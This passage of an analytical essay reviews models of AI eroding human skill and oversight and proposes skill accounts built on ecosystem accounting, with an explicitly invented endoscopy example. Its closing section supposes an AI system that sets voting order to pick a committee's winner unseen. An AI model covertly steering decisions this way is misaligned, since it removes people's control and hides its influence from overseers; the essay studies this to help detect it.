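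The mathematics of 2026 shows that the assumption does not hold in general. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude settled the question for everyone, and other mathematicians can build on the theorem without having read the proof. Acemoglu and colleagues had already named formal proof checking as a setting where synthetic data can produce real novelty, so the discovery fits their extension. But it challenges their decision to hold AI's contribution fixed while its personal advice improves, since the same models make discoveries and give advice. If AI added 2.6 per period in the example, general knowledge would stay at 3.96 even if people made no effort.

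Few other fields can rely on a program to check their work, and AI output that nobody checks may add errors to the stock of knowledge as well as enlarge it.

More importantly for an account of human capacity, X measures what is publicly known rather than what anyone understands. AI could keep X high while people lost the ability to tell whether the results were right or answered the question they cared about, and the model would still count that society as having avoided collapse.

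### Is advice worthless without understanding?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge. If it had even a small value by itself, people would make some effort even when there was no general knowledge. That effort would produce some general knowledge, so zero would no longer be a steady state.

The assumption is reasonable for someone who has to interpret advice and decide what to do, but less so for someone who can simply follow it. A patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology, and an investor doesn't need to understand bonds if a system trades on her behalf. Such a system still depends on general knowledge, but that knowledge could be in the AI.

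The model's most distinctive prediction, according to Kallel and El Louadi, is that AI gets worse as human knowledge declines. In the basic equations, though, the accuracy of the advice, a, stays constant while X falls, so people lose the ability to use advice that is still accurate. A finding that AI advice had not deteriorated would therefore count against their version of the model but not against the original.

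In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) assume that AI gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. People in their model choose between working themselves, using AI and doing nothing. In one illustration, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. But each set of conditions has only one stable outcome, so there is no hysteresis, and people would go back to doing the work themselves if AI were withdrawn.

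### A capability threshold at 0.85

Two papers from March 2026 simulate the loss of human capacity more directly. *The enrichment paradox* has one equation for human capability H and one for the share of work that people delegate, D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α·(H + ε)·(1 − H)·(1 − D) − β·H·D

dD/dt = γ·(K − H)·(1 − D)·D + δ·D²·(1 − D)

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People learn only from work they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε makes it possible to relearn after losing all skill. People delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own, at a speed set by γ, and when others delegate, at a speed set by δ.

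In simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, average capability ends at 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90, and 0.05 when K is 0.95. The paper places the threshold at a K of about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. When K is 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. In a separate set of runs, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raises it from 0.13 to 0.35.

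The threshold at 0.85 depends on random variation in the simulations, which pushes some people into dependence at lower values of K. Without that variation, a population that starts with full skill and no delegation keeps its skill for any K below 1. The threshold's location therefore depends on the amount of randomness as well as the other parameters.

The paper compares K with real systems by dividing AI benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 scores 0.86 on this measure and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scores 0.96, so AI would have passed the threshold in 2023. Studies of unaided skill have not found anything like the predicted collapse, though the paper doesn't specify how many years its 200 steps represent.

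The paper derives its forgetting rates from four fields, and only one of them offers a direct measurement of people losing a skill.

| Field | Evidence used | Forgetting rate | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% lower after practice with plain GPT-4 | 0.047 per session | The students learned less than their classmates but lost no skill |
| Endoscopy | Detection 21% lower after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | Nobody randomised the doctors, and a later trial found no clear loss |
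| Spatial memory | Correlation of −0.68 between use of satellite navigation and memory decline | 0.01 per month | A correlation does not show how large the decline was |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task | 0.002 per month | The share of pilots who fail is not the share of skill they have lost |

For the pilots, the paper cites a study of what they were thinking about while the automation flew. It also fits its model to mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but the model takes internet adoption as given, so the fit tests only the equation for capability. It does not test the feedback that creates the threshold, in which lost skill leads to more delegation. The paper accepts that current evidence does not support the threshold and calls it a hypothesis.

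Its claim that recovery would take centuries after a decade of delegation is weaker still. The paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 time units in one passage and, in another, about 2,000 units to regain half of full capability from nothing. Solving the capability equation for that second case with the stated values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01, no AI) gives about 92. The figure of 2,000 ignores that relearning, though very slow at first, speeds up as skill returns. If β is also 0.05, a value within the range the paper simulates, losing 99% of a skill through full delegation also takes about 92 units, so recovery would be roughly as slow as the loss.

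### The policy-myopia model

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, considers governments rather than individual workers. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises and neglecting risks that build up slowly. Sahoo argues that AI systems which amplify whatever attracts attention will make it worse. Institutions then use up their experts on emergencies, become less able to question the AI's recommendations, and delegate more. Their capacity C changes each year according to

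Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ·(1 − δ·Dₜ − α·uₜ)

where D is the share of decisions they delegate and u is 1 if their capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity a year. It reaches "irreversibility" after 15 to 20 years. With lower rates this takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher ones 8 to 12.

Nothing in the equation allows capacity to grow, so every loss is permanent by assumption. The equation therefore cannot produce Sahoo's reported result that a full redesign of institutions would let capacity recover. Sahoo also gives no value for the threshold and no formula for how delegation responds to capacity, so nobody could reproduce the dates from the published description. A quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage every year will eventually fall below any positive level, so a threshold is expected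 under all three sets of rates, though Sahoo takes it as a sign of robustness.

The sources Sahoo cites give little support for the rates. The source for a 10% to 20% monthly loss of cognitive skill is an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A 10% monthly loss would in any case compound to 72% a year, not 9%. The source for an 8% annual decline after Britain privatised prisons is a book from 1989, three years before the country's first privately run prison opened.

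Sahoo's historical test has a similar problem. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, or 86% of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. Total federal spending in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. Even without these numbers, it is plausible that crises drain the capacity to prevent later crises, but nothing in the model supports expecting the damage within 20 years rather than 100.

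### Irreversible, or slow and costly?

A loss is irreversible only if nothing people could do would restore what they had. Most of these models show only that one remedy, withdrawing AI, works slowly or not at all.

| Model | What happens if AI is withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Knowledge collapse, stock above the threshold | Knowledge recovers |
| Knowledge collapse, stock below the threshold | Knowledge keeps falling unless people do something else as well |
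| *The enrichment paradox* | Capability recovers, very slowly at first |
| Policy myopia | Capacity never recovers, because the equation has no term for rebuilding |
| Baumann and colleagues | People return to doing the work themselves |

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes another model with a stable state of zero capacity and an unstable threshold. The model's high-capacity state disappears above a critical intensity of AI use, much as in the knowledge-collapse model.

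In the knowledge-collapse model, people still have options besides withdrawing the AI once knowledge falls below the threshold. In the example, the stock of knowledge at period 20 was 0.80, too low to recover when the AI was withdrawn. If two such communities of 6,000 then began to share everything they learned, the threshold would fall below 0.80 and their knowledge would grow again. A government could also pay people to learn and publish, replacing the private reward that had become too small.

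America's loss of the Fogbank process and Britain's loss of expertise in submarine design were expensive but reversible. Both countries noticed the problem and had governments that could order and pay for the work of rebuilding. None of the models of lost skill or knowledge accounts for whether people would still be able to order and fund such work. If people had lost their influence over budgets and institutions, as in the gradual disempowerment thesis, a skill could stay lost even if they wanted it back and rebuilding it was affordable.

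## What would an account of these losses contain?

The models of irreversible loss need figures that nobody collects, such as how much skill a profession has, how fast it is losing that skill, and why. An account could supply them. The closest precedents are accounts of forests, wetlands and rivers, natural resources that can also deteriorate without any change in a market price. The example here is an account for endoscopists in an imaginary country. All its numbers are invented to show how the entries fit together.

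### The layout of ecosystem accounts

The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024) records an ecosystem's size (extent) separately from its quality (condition). A third account covers the services the ecosystem provides to people, and monetary values come last.

| Account | A wetland | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Hectares | Number of endoscopists and hospital units |
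| Condition | Water quality and species, against a reference state | Performance without AI, against a reference level |
| Services | Clean water, flood protection | Growths found, AI errors caught, trainees taught |
| Money value | Value of the services now and in future | Value of the services now and in future |

The physical accounts are an international standard, but the chapters on money are only principles and recommendations, and a country can leave money out. The United Nations' *An Introduction to Ecosystem Accounting* reports that Uganda recorded 2.7 million hectares of shea trees in 1990 and 2.1 million in 2015. This 22% loss was enough to prompt government conservation programmes. South Africa's accounts show why condition needs its own entry. The ecological condition of its rivers declined by 10% between 1999 and 2011, which a measure of their length would not have shown.

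In ecosystem accounting, a burned forest usually still counts as forest in the extent account, and the condition account records the damage. An endoscopist who is out of practice likewise still counts as an endoscopist. Statisticians don't usually record the condition of machines, because they assume the market price reflects it. Most ecosystems have no price. Endoscopists have a wage, but it pays for what they can do with AI, so it need not reflect how well they work without it.

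The account also needs a reference level for condition. For endoscopists, this could be their average unaided performance in the last year before AI arrived. The reference level is only a fixed point for comparison, so a country might still reasonably decide that it no longer needs that much unaided skill.

### An invented year

The country starts the year with 1,000 endoscopists in 100 hospital units. During the year 40 doctors qualify and 50 leave, so it ends with 990.

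The account measures expertise in full-skill equivalents. A doctor who performs at the reference level without AI counts as 1, and one who performs at 80% of that level counts as 0.8. The account measures oversight ability the same way, using doctors' scores at catching the AI's errors. Institutional capacity is the number of units that could run a normal day's service without AI.

| | Expertise | Oversight ability | Institutional capacity (units) |
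|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 900 | 800 | 80 |
| Training, at the standard of earlier cohorts | +34 | +32 | +3 |
| Practice, refresher courses and drills | +15 | +20 | +5 |
| Retirement and departures | −50 | −45 | −4 |
| Disuse | −38 | −37 | −9 |
| Missed training | −6 | −10 | −1 |
| Change of AI system | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 855 | 745 | 74 |

The 40 new doctors averaged 0.70 without AI, so they added 28 to expertise. If they had trained as earlier cohorts did, they would have averaged 0.85 and added 34. The account shows the shortfall of 6 on its own line. The 50 experienced doctors who left averaged 1.00. The change of AI system affects only oversight, because the new model makes errors that doctors have not yet learned to recognise.

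The number of endoscopists fell by 1%, but their combined expertise fell by 5%, from 900 to 855. Not all of that loss is due to AI. Departures would have exceeded new training by 16 even if newcomers had learned as much as their predecessors. The other 29 consist of the 6 from missed training and a net loss of 23 among doctors who stayed. Even the 23 could have other causes, such as ageing, so the accountant would need to compare doctors who use AI heavily with similar doctors who use it less.

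She also couldn't observe the +15 and −38 directly. Retesting the doctors who stayed would give her only the net figure of −23, and to split it she would also have to test people before and after their refresher courses. In the United Nations' extent accounts, a country that lacks the data for separate entries can record just the opening stock, the closing stock and the net change.

The services account for the same year could still look excellent, if AI helped doctors find more growths.

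### How to count each loss once

The simplest mistake would be to count the missed training twice, by entering the new doctors at their actual level, +28, which already reflects the shortfall, and then subtracting 6 for it.

Overlap between the columns is harder to handle. Suppose a doctor stops recognising flat growths, which are easy to miss. Her expertise falls, and her oversight score may fall too, because she no longer notices when the AI misses one. If she was the only person who could lead her unit without AI, the unit also drops out of the third column. All three entries are correct because they measure different things, but adding their money values would count some of the harm more than once.

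Ecosystem accountants have a similar problem with fish, because a stock of fish is both a natural resource and part of the lake it lives in. The United Nations advises accountants to divide the monetary value between the two before adding them up.

For endoscopy, the accountant could value the whole team's losses together. Suppose that in an AI failure, the loss of expertise alone would lead doctors to miss growths in 400 more patients, and the loss of oversight alone would add 300. If many of these are the same patients, both losses together might add only 500, and the accountant would value that total instead of the sum of 700. The combined harm could also exceed that sum, because weaker oversight may let a fault last longer.

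Teaching raises the same issue over time. When a senior doctor trains a junior one, patients benefit later through the junior doctor's work. Ecosystem accountants call this kind of contribution, like bees pollinating a crop, an intermediate service. An accountant can record the teaching in physical terms, but adding its value to the full value of the junior doctor's work would count it twice.

### Measuring each line

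Filling in the expertise column requires regularly testing a random sample of doctors without AI. One way to do this is to switch the AI off during real examinations, but that takes a very large number of examinations. In the example, average expertise falls from 0.90 to 0.86, which would lower the detection rate by about 1 percentage point if the reference level were 28%. An office would need about 29,000 examinations a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

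Recorded examinations are far more efficient, because every clip can contain a growth whose position the testers know. If doctors find 80% of these growths at first, the same proportional decline would lower the rate to about 77%. An office could detect that drop with about 2,600 viewings a year, or 26 clips for each of 100 doctors.

This assumes it tests the same doctors each year. If it drew a new sample each year, and doctors' detection rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its chance of detecting the decline would drop from 80% to about 40%. It should therefore keep most of the same doctors each year and add newly qualified ones.

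A recording can't show whether a doctor steers the camera well enough to bring a growth into view, so a few live tests would still be necessary. These raise a question of consent, because a patient examined without AI may face a higher risk just so that the doctor's skill can be measured. One solution would be to run the AI silently and show the doctor its findings before the examination ends, so that she can go back for anything she missed. Patients should still be able to refuse to take part.

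To test oversight ability, the office could insert errors into the AI's output, again using recordings because doing this during a live procedure would endanger the patient. It could delete the AI's marker from a real growth or place one on healthy tissue, then record which changes each doctor notices.

Measuring institutional capacity requires drills in which units run a normal day's service without AI. The office would have to test all or nearly all of the 100 units, because a sample would be too imprecise to be of much use. If it tested 20 units and 74% passed, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so it couldn't distinguish a pass rate of 74% from one of 80%. Testing so many units makes this the most expensive column.

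Counting qualified successors is cheaper than running drills and could fill the years between them. Because a hospital can write anyone's name on a list, the count needs a definition of "qualified". For example, it could require a successor to have led the service without AI several times in the past year. A doctor named as successor for three posts should count only once, since she can't fill all three at the same time.

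### Refusals and gaming

Doctors might refuse a test that could embarrass them or get them fired. Suppose a fifth of the sample refuses, and these doctors would have averaged 0.70 while the others average 0.90. The true average is 0.86, but the office would report 0.90. Such refusals could hide the example's entire decline for the year. The office would get more cooperation if it paid doctors for their time and kept individual results from employers, as statistical offices already do with tax and census data.

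Under this protection, the results can't be used to decide who needs retraining. A hospital would have to run its own tests for that, and using the same tests for both purposes would probably spoil the national figures.

Hospitals have reasons to game the results too, especially if funding or permission to use AI depends on them. They could hold refresher courses the week before a test, put their best staff on duty for a drill, or teach doctors to recognise the test's clips. Some preparation is harmless or even useful. For example, monthly practice sessions make staff more capable, even if the hospital runs them only because it expects a drill. Preparation is harmful when it improves the score without improving the work, or when its effects wear off within weeks.

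It would help if the office kept the test dates unannounced and chose who takes part. It could also replace most of the clips each year and keep a few secret ones to compare scores over time. If scores rose on the longest-used clips but not on new ones of equal difficulty, doctors would probably be learning the test.

### Two values for the same loss

An accountant could use the cost of rebuilding to value the 29 units of expertise that the country lost through disuse and missed training. Suppose restoring a lapsed unit costs £40,000 in supervised practice and lost working time, and creating one in doctors who never had the skill costs £100,000. Rebuilding all 29 would then cost 23 × £40,000 + 6 × £100,000, or about £1.5 million.

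She could instead value the harm that the lost skill would have prevented. Suppose the AI fails across the country for three months, during which 50,000 patients have colonoscopies. The loss of 29 units lowers unaided detection by about 0.8 percentage points, so doctors miss growths in about 400 more patients. Most of these growths would never become cancer, but some would. If she values the average harm at £5,000 for each of these patients, the lost skill adds £2 million to the cost of the failure.

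The expected harm depends on how likely such a failure is and how long it lasts. The following table assumes that the loss of skill lasts ten years, and it leaves out discounting.

| Chance of failure per year | Length of failure | Expected harm over ten years | Cost of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 months | £0.2 million | £1.5 million |
| 1 in 20 | 3 months | £1 million | £1.5 million |
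| 1 in 20 | 1 year | £4 million | £1.5 million |
| 1 in 5 | 1 year | £16 million | £1.5 million |

The highest estimate of harm is 80 times the lowest, although the number of doctors and their test scores are the same in every row. The United Nations has a similar difficulty accounting for ecosystems that protect people from rare events. A coastal wetland provides no protection service if nobody expects a damaging storm, and its value rises with the likelihood of one.

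When accountants can estimate both the cost of replacing an ecosystem's service and the damage that service prevents, the United Nations tells them to use the lower figure. The same reasoning applies to skill. Nobody should spend £1.5 million replacing a skill to prevent £0.2 million of harm, so the loss in that case is £0.2 million. If the replacement would prevent £16 million of harm, a sensible health service would pay for it and lose only the £1.5 million.

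But the rule assumes that the health service would rebuild, and in time. If it has no plan to do so, or if retraining takes longer than the failure, patients suffer the full harm and the higher figure is right. The rule also defines replacement cost as the cost of a substitute that does the same job, such as a water treatment plant in place of a wetland. Rebuilding is closer to restoration, and the United Nations sees no particular reason why restoration costs should match the value of the lost services.

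A third difficulty is that national accounts don't place a direct value on health. They would include the cost of treating the extra cancers but not the years of life patients lost, which could make up most of the £5,000.

A single published figure would therefore depend mainly on the office's guess about AI failures, and readers could easily mistake it for a measurement of skill. The office would do better to publish the physical table every year, alongside the cost of rebuilding and the harm under several stated scenarios. *WISE Accounts* (Hoekstra, Wiebe and Aponte, 2026) proposes a broader system on a similar principle, with separate accounts in money, mass, people and time.

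Ecosystem accounting also offers a precedent for deciding whose income the loss should reduce, which was unclear for AccComp. The standard method charges the damage to whoever suffers it, and an alternative charges whoever caused it. In the United Nations' worked example of the alternative, a farmer causes damage worth 15 but bears only 10 of it. The other 5 falls on an "ecosystem trustee", an imaginary body that holds assets on behalf of nature. The accounts charge the farmer the full 15, then show a transfer of 5 between the farmer and the trustee. An accountant could similarly charge a hospital for skill lost through its use of AI, and show separately how much of the loss fell on its doctors or on the health service as a whole.

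### Two alternatives from 2026

Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, proposes a national measure called the Effective Cognitive Population (ECP). It adjusts a country's population for human capital and for how ready the country is to use AI:

ECP = N · H · (1 + A·C), where H = e^((S − 325)/100)

N is the population, and S is the country's score on the World Bank's Human Capital Index Plus, on which 325 represents full potential. A combines digital infrastructure with innovation, and C covers regulation and ethics. Both run from 0 to 1 and come from the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. Shin leaves out that index's human capital component to avoid counting human capital twice.

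Suppose a country has 10 million people, S = 225, A = 0.6 and C = 0.7. Its ECP is 10 million × 0.368 × 1.42, or about 5.2 million. If better infrastructure raises A to 0.8, ECP rises by 10%, to about 5.7 million. The formula doesn't measure what people can do without AI, so a country that lost skill by adopting AI could score higher.

Shin tested the measure against the total output of 144 countries in 2024. It accounted for 88% of the variation, a modest improvement on the 85% for population adjusted for human capital alone. The data did not support the assumption that A and C reinforce each other, but Shin keeps it as a planning rule. Fitting output is also the wrong test for an account of lost skill, because output can hold up while skill is lost. Shin does not present the ECP as a measure of AI's effect on productivity or as a forecast of population decline.

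The other proposal, *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, is a protocol for a firm to use before it automates a single role. The firm first checks that automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores the role from 0 to 1 on the risks of losing tacit knowledge, becoming less resilient, breaking future regulations and damaging trust. If either of the first two scores is 0.70 or more, the firm should keep the human role. With high scores on the other two, people supervise the AI or use it as an aid.

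The score for tacit knowledge is

0.4 · (1 − κ) + 0.3 · IR + 0.3 · CM

where κ is how fully the firm could write down the judgement the role requires, IR is how hard the knowledge would be to regain, and CM is how much depends on the role. One example, a senior role that takes five years' experience, scores 0.56 and passes. The protocol also assumes that this risk grows by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so after five years the same role would score 0.71 and fail.

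Unlike an account of past losses, this approach lets a firm act before the skill is lost. But its scores are forecasts based on a job's characteristics, and nobody tests the people who do the job. The weights, the thresholds and the assumed rate of 0.03 come from a consensus among the laboratory's own staff. Repeated tests like those in the endoscopy account could replace that rate with a measured one.

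The protocol also includes a warning about near-total automation, which applies when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, unless a regulation requires a person somewhere in the process. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues reason that such a person gives the firm a way to recover. That holds only if she can still do the work, but the requirement cancels the warning even if she is a reviewer who has lost all ability to spot errors.

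The protocol has not been validated. Its worked examples use simplified roles, and results are not yet available from a study comparing its scores with the outcomes of past automation decisions. Several inputs are judgements on a five-point scale, but nobody has measured whether two analysts would score the same role alike. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cutting costs, so they want a signed record of every change. That record would reveal changes to the thresholds but not inaccurate scores, such as a 2 for expert judgement when the role deserved a 4.

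## Could such accounts give warning in time?

An accurate account of lost skill is useless as a warning if it appears after the skill has become too hard to recover. No account of lost oversight ability has existed long enough for anyone to check whether it gives warning. But economists have tested the most similar measure, genuine saving, against what happened afterwards.

### Has genuine saving predicted later well-being?

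In theory, a country's genuine saving per head in any year should equal the present value of all later changes in its consumption per head. Researchers test this by fitting a line:

present value of later changes in consumption = β₀ + β₁ × genuine saving

If the theory and the data were perfect, β₀ would be 0 and β₁ would be 1. A much easier test is whether β₁ is positive, meaning that higher saving tends to come before larger gains.

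Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent (2008), in *Comprehensive Wealth and Future Consumption*, compared saving in 64 developing countries from 1970 to 1982 with changes in consumption over the next 20 years. They found good evidence of a positive β₁, the coefficient relating saving to later changes in consumption, only when the saving figures deducted the depletion of natural resources. Even then, β₁ was significantly below 1. They conclude that genuine saving can signal future consumption only if it includes that deduction. This supports adding neglected assets to the accounts, since saving was a less reliable signal when the figures left out the loss of a shrinking asset.

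The evidence on human capital is less encouraging. *Testing Genuine Savings as a forward-looking indicator of future well-being* (Greasley et al.) describes an earlier test on 93 countries in which adding education spending weakened the link. The researchers who ran that test suspected that spending is a poor measure of changes in human capital.

Greasley et al. ran a much longer test, using British data from 1765 to 2000. They compared genuine saving with changes in real wages over the following 20, 50 or 100 years, and with changes in consumption per head from 1870, when those figures begin. The strict test failed in almost every version. Over 100 years, with later gains discounted at 2.5% a year, β₁ was 2.71 for wages and 1.04 for consumption. The consumption figure is close to the predicted value of 1, but the two series failed a test for a stable long-run relationship, so they may simply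 have been rising at the same time. It also comes from only about 40 starting years, and the 100-year periods that follow them overlap heavily.

The results moved closer to the theory when Greasley et al. added the value of technological progress, and one version passed the strict test over 100 years. That version counts the productivity growth of the following 30 years, which an accountant at the time could not have known. The technology term is also large enough to hide other changes. It averaged about 21% of GDP in the second half of the twentieth century, while genuine saving without it peaked at around 14%. If AI raises productivity, a country's total could stay strongly positive while the country loses skill worth several per cent of GDP, so any warning would have to come from the separate entry for skill.

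Genuine saving has also given false alarms. When Greasley et al. adjusted the measure for wealth being shared among a growing population, it was negative throughout the nineteenth century, even though British wages were much higher by the century's end. They suspect errors in their estimate of total wealth. They also report that a 2006 World Bank test found genuine saving a good predictor on average, but with many false positives and false negatives.

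These tests all check whether more saving goes with larger later gains, but not whether genuine saving falls before a sudden collapse. Protecting oversight ability would require that kind of warning.

### Why a forecast can hide the loss

Shadow prices depend on a forecast, so they can understate the loss of human oversight. Firms delegate more when they expect AI to be reliable. An accountant who shares their expectation will put a low price on people's ability to catch AI's errors, so she will record only a small loss even if firms are cutting oversight quickly. If the expectation is wrong, the mistake that led firms to cut oversight will also have led her to undervalue what was lost.

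Thresholds make the pricing harder but not impossible. *Evaluating Projects and Assessing Sustainable Development in Imperfect Economies* (Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler, 2003) does not assume that the economy is "convex", a condition that rules out many sudden shifts, so its theory can cover a shallow lake that turns from clear to murky once it has absorbed enough pollution. But the price of a small change is a poor guide to the value of a large one that crosses a threshold. If everyone knew exactly where the threshold was, well-being could jump at that point, leaving no single price there. Uncertainty about its position helps, because expected well-being then changes gradually as the threshold gets closer.

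### Salt under Australian farmland

Walker, Pearson and colleagues (2009), in *Incorporating Resilience in the Assessment of Inclusive Wealth*, put a price on the distance to such a threshold. They studied the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, a farming region in south-eastern Australia where tree clearing and irrigation had raised the water table. When the water comes within about 2 metres of the surface, it carries salt up into the soil, and the damage can last for decades. Until then, pasture grows as well with water 3 metres down as 20 metres down. Land prices did not reflect the risk either, because buyers believed that the region's 500 or so pumps had salinity under control.

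Walker and colleagues treat the distance between the water table and the 2-metre threshold as a capital stock, X, which they call resilience. They assume that the chance of crossing the threshold in a given month is

θ · e^(−η·X)

where θ is the chance when no resilience is left and η is how fast the chance falls as resilience grows. From local records, they estimate that with 1 metre of resilience the chance is about 3% a month. Extra resilience makes the land more likely to stay healthy in each future month. Multiplying that gain in probability by the monthly value of healthy land, then discounting and adding up, gives the shadow price.

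In 1991 the price was about $4.6 million for each extra 10 centimetres. A long drought then lowered the water table by half a metre in ten years, so the region gained about $23 million in resilience. The area of farmland hadn't changed, and an account without resilience would have shown no gain.

That price assumes that normal rainfall returns after 2001. If the drought continues, the outlook for salinity is better, yet the price of resilience is higher, at about $5.7 million. This seems to be because the model predicts that the land will eventually turn saline under normal rainfall, so extra resilience only delays the damage. If the water table keeps falling, land that survives the early years will probably stay healthy, and extra resilience may protect it permanently. A forecast can therefore set the price of resilience too low by being too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

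Walker and colleagues make clear that their numbers are uncertain. They tried other values of θ and η that give the same 3% monthly chance at 1 metre, and one pair lowered the price from $4.6 million to $1.8 million. Their main equation also implies that, if the water table fell steadily, the land had only about a 15% chance of getting from 1991 to 2001 without turning saline. It did not turn saline, so either the region was lucky or the equation overstates the risk.

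### Putting a price on spare oversight

The method could help with oversight ability, which can also shrink for years without affecting output. *A resilience perspective of the SEEA* argues that ecosystem accounts that leave out resilience will overvalue assets that have become more likely to collapse. A skill account modelled on those accounts would have the same fault.

In the invented endoscopy account, doctors' combined oversight ability fell from 800 to 745 in a year. Suppose that below 600 the country would have too few capable doctors to train the next generation, and so could not recover. *The Economics of Tipping Points* describes a similar limit in nature, where some species die out once their population falls below a minimum. The country's resilience, measured as its oversight ability minus 600, fell from 200 to 145.

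Suppose also that θ is 0.5 a year and η is 0.02, that crossing the minimum costs £1 million in every later year, and that the discount rate is 4%. If resilience stays at its current level, the expected value of keeping oversight is 1.04 / (0.04 + h) million pounds, where h is the yearly chance of crossing. The shadow price is how much one more unit of resilience raises this value.

| Oversight ability above the minimum | Yearly chance of crossing it | Shadow price of one more unit |
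|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1% | £15,000 |
| 200 | 0.9% | £79,000 |
| 145 | 2.8% | £126,000 |
| 50 | 18% | £76,000 |
| 10 | 41% | £42,000 |

The price rises as the danger of falling below the minimum grows, but drops once that is likely to happen within a few years, because another unit of capacity would then delay it only briefly. An office that watched only the price could mistake a country close to collapse for one with plenty of capacity to spare, so it should also publish the distance to the minimum.

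The fall from 200 to 145 reduces expected wealth by about £5.8 million. An optimist who sets θ at 0.05 would calculate a loss of only £1.1 million from the same test results. The minimum is also uncertain, and if it were 700 instead of 600, the country would have only 45 units to spare.

When good data are missing, Walker and colleagues suggest asking whether the system might shift into a different state, how the shift would affect well-being, and how likely it is. For oversight, the models of collapse give some reason to suspect a threshold. An office could roughly estimate the harm from crossing it, but nobody can yet give a credible probability that this will happen.

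### Rising variance and slower recovery

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that don't require a forecast. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small shocks, and because each disturbance lasts longer, its measurements also vary more. A simple equation shows why:

xₜ₊₁ = φ·xₜ + random shock

Here x is the distance from the normal level, and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. Half of a disturbance is gone after one period if φ is 0.5, but only after between six and seven periods if φ is 0.9. The variance of x equals the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − φ²), so it is about four times as large when φ is 0.9 as when φ is 0.5.

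These signs can work. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and reported in *Science* in 2011 that warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. They measured the lake frequently and compared it with a similar one nearby.

An account of skill would have far less data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.8, an office would need roughly 100 measurements before the change and 100 after it. That would take two centuries of yearly tests or about four years of weekly ones, and the weekly results would be noisy. If a department plants 50 errors a week in its AI's output and its reviewers catch 80% of them on average, the share caught each week will vary by about 6 percentage points through chance alone.

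Variance could also rise without any tipping point, for example because a hospital changed AI systems twice in a year. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that studying only systems that collapsed makes the warning signs seem more reliable than they are, because collapses that happen by chance can show the same patterns. A collapse can also come without warning if AI use grows so fast that skill passes a threshold before anyone can see recovery slowing.

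A more practical approach is to cause a small disturbance and time the recovery. For example, a hospital might need one day to restore normal service after switching off its AI this year, and three days in an identical drill next year. Comparing the drills shows whether the hospital's ability to recover is getting worse without requiring a century of data, though it doesn't locate a threshold.

### RAND's model of human agency

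People could lose more than skill. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, instead measure who is able to decide. According to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux started by asking how people would know if they had begun to lose their agency.

The model draws on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a question if its members agree, regardless of what everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They say these measures apply to many kinds of decision, from elections to the running of critical infrastructure.

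In this model, AI can reduce human agency when fewer people take part in decisions, when AI systems gain decision-making power, or when AI controls which options reach the people who decide. The end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Who belongs to that coalition matters a great deal, because a committee that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all its members.

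Suppose a hospital committee of three decides by majority, so any of the three possible pairs of members can settle a question by agreeing. The table compares what the coalition measures and a skill account would record in different cases, assuming that doctors who leave the committee keep their skills.

| Committee | All-human pairs | Mixed pairs | All-AI pairs | Skill account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
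| Three skilled doctors | 3 | 0 | 0 | No loss |
| Three doctors who can no longer spot AI errors | 3 | 0 | 0 | Loss |
| Two skilled doctors and one AI system | 1 | 2 | 0 | No loss |
| One skilled doctor and two AI systems | 0 | 2 | 1 | No loss |

In the last case, a skill account shows nothing wrong, even though people cannot decide anything unless an AI system agrees. If the two AI systems are copies of the same model and always vote alike, the doctor's vote never matters, which in practice is the end state. In the second case, the three doctors approve whatever the AI recommends but keep all their formal power, so the coalition measures show no change. A test with planted errors would reveal the problem.

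Control over the agenda is harder to see. Suppose three skilled doctors must choose between treatments A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. In two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two votes to one. An AI system that sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. To get A, it holds the vote between B and C first, and A then beats the winner, B. To get C, it starts with A against B. Because humans cast every vote, a simple count of votes would not reveal the system's influence.

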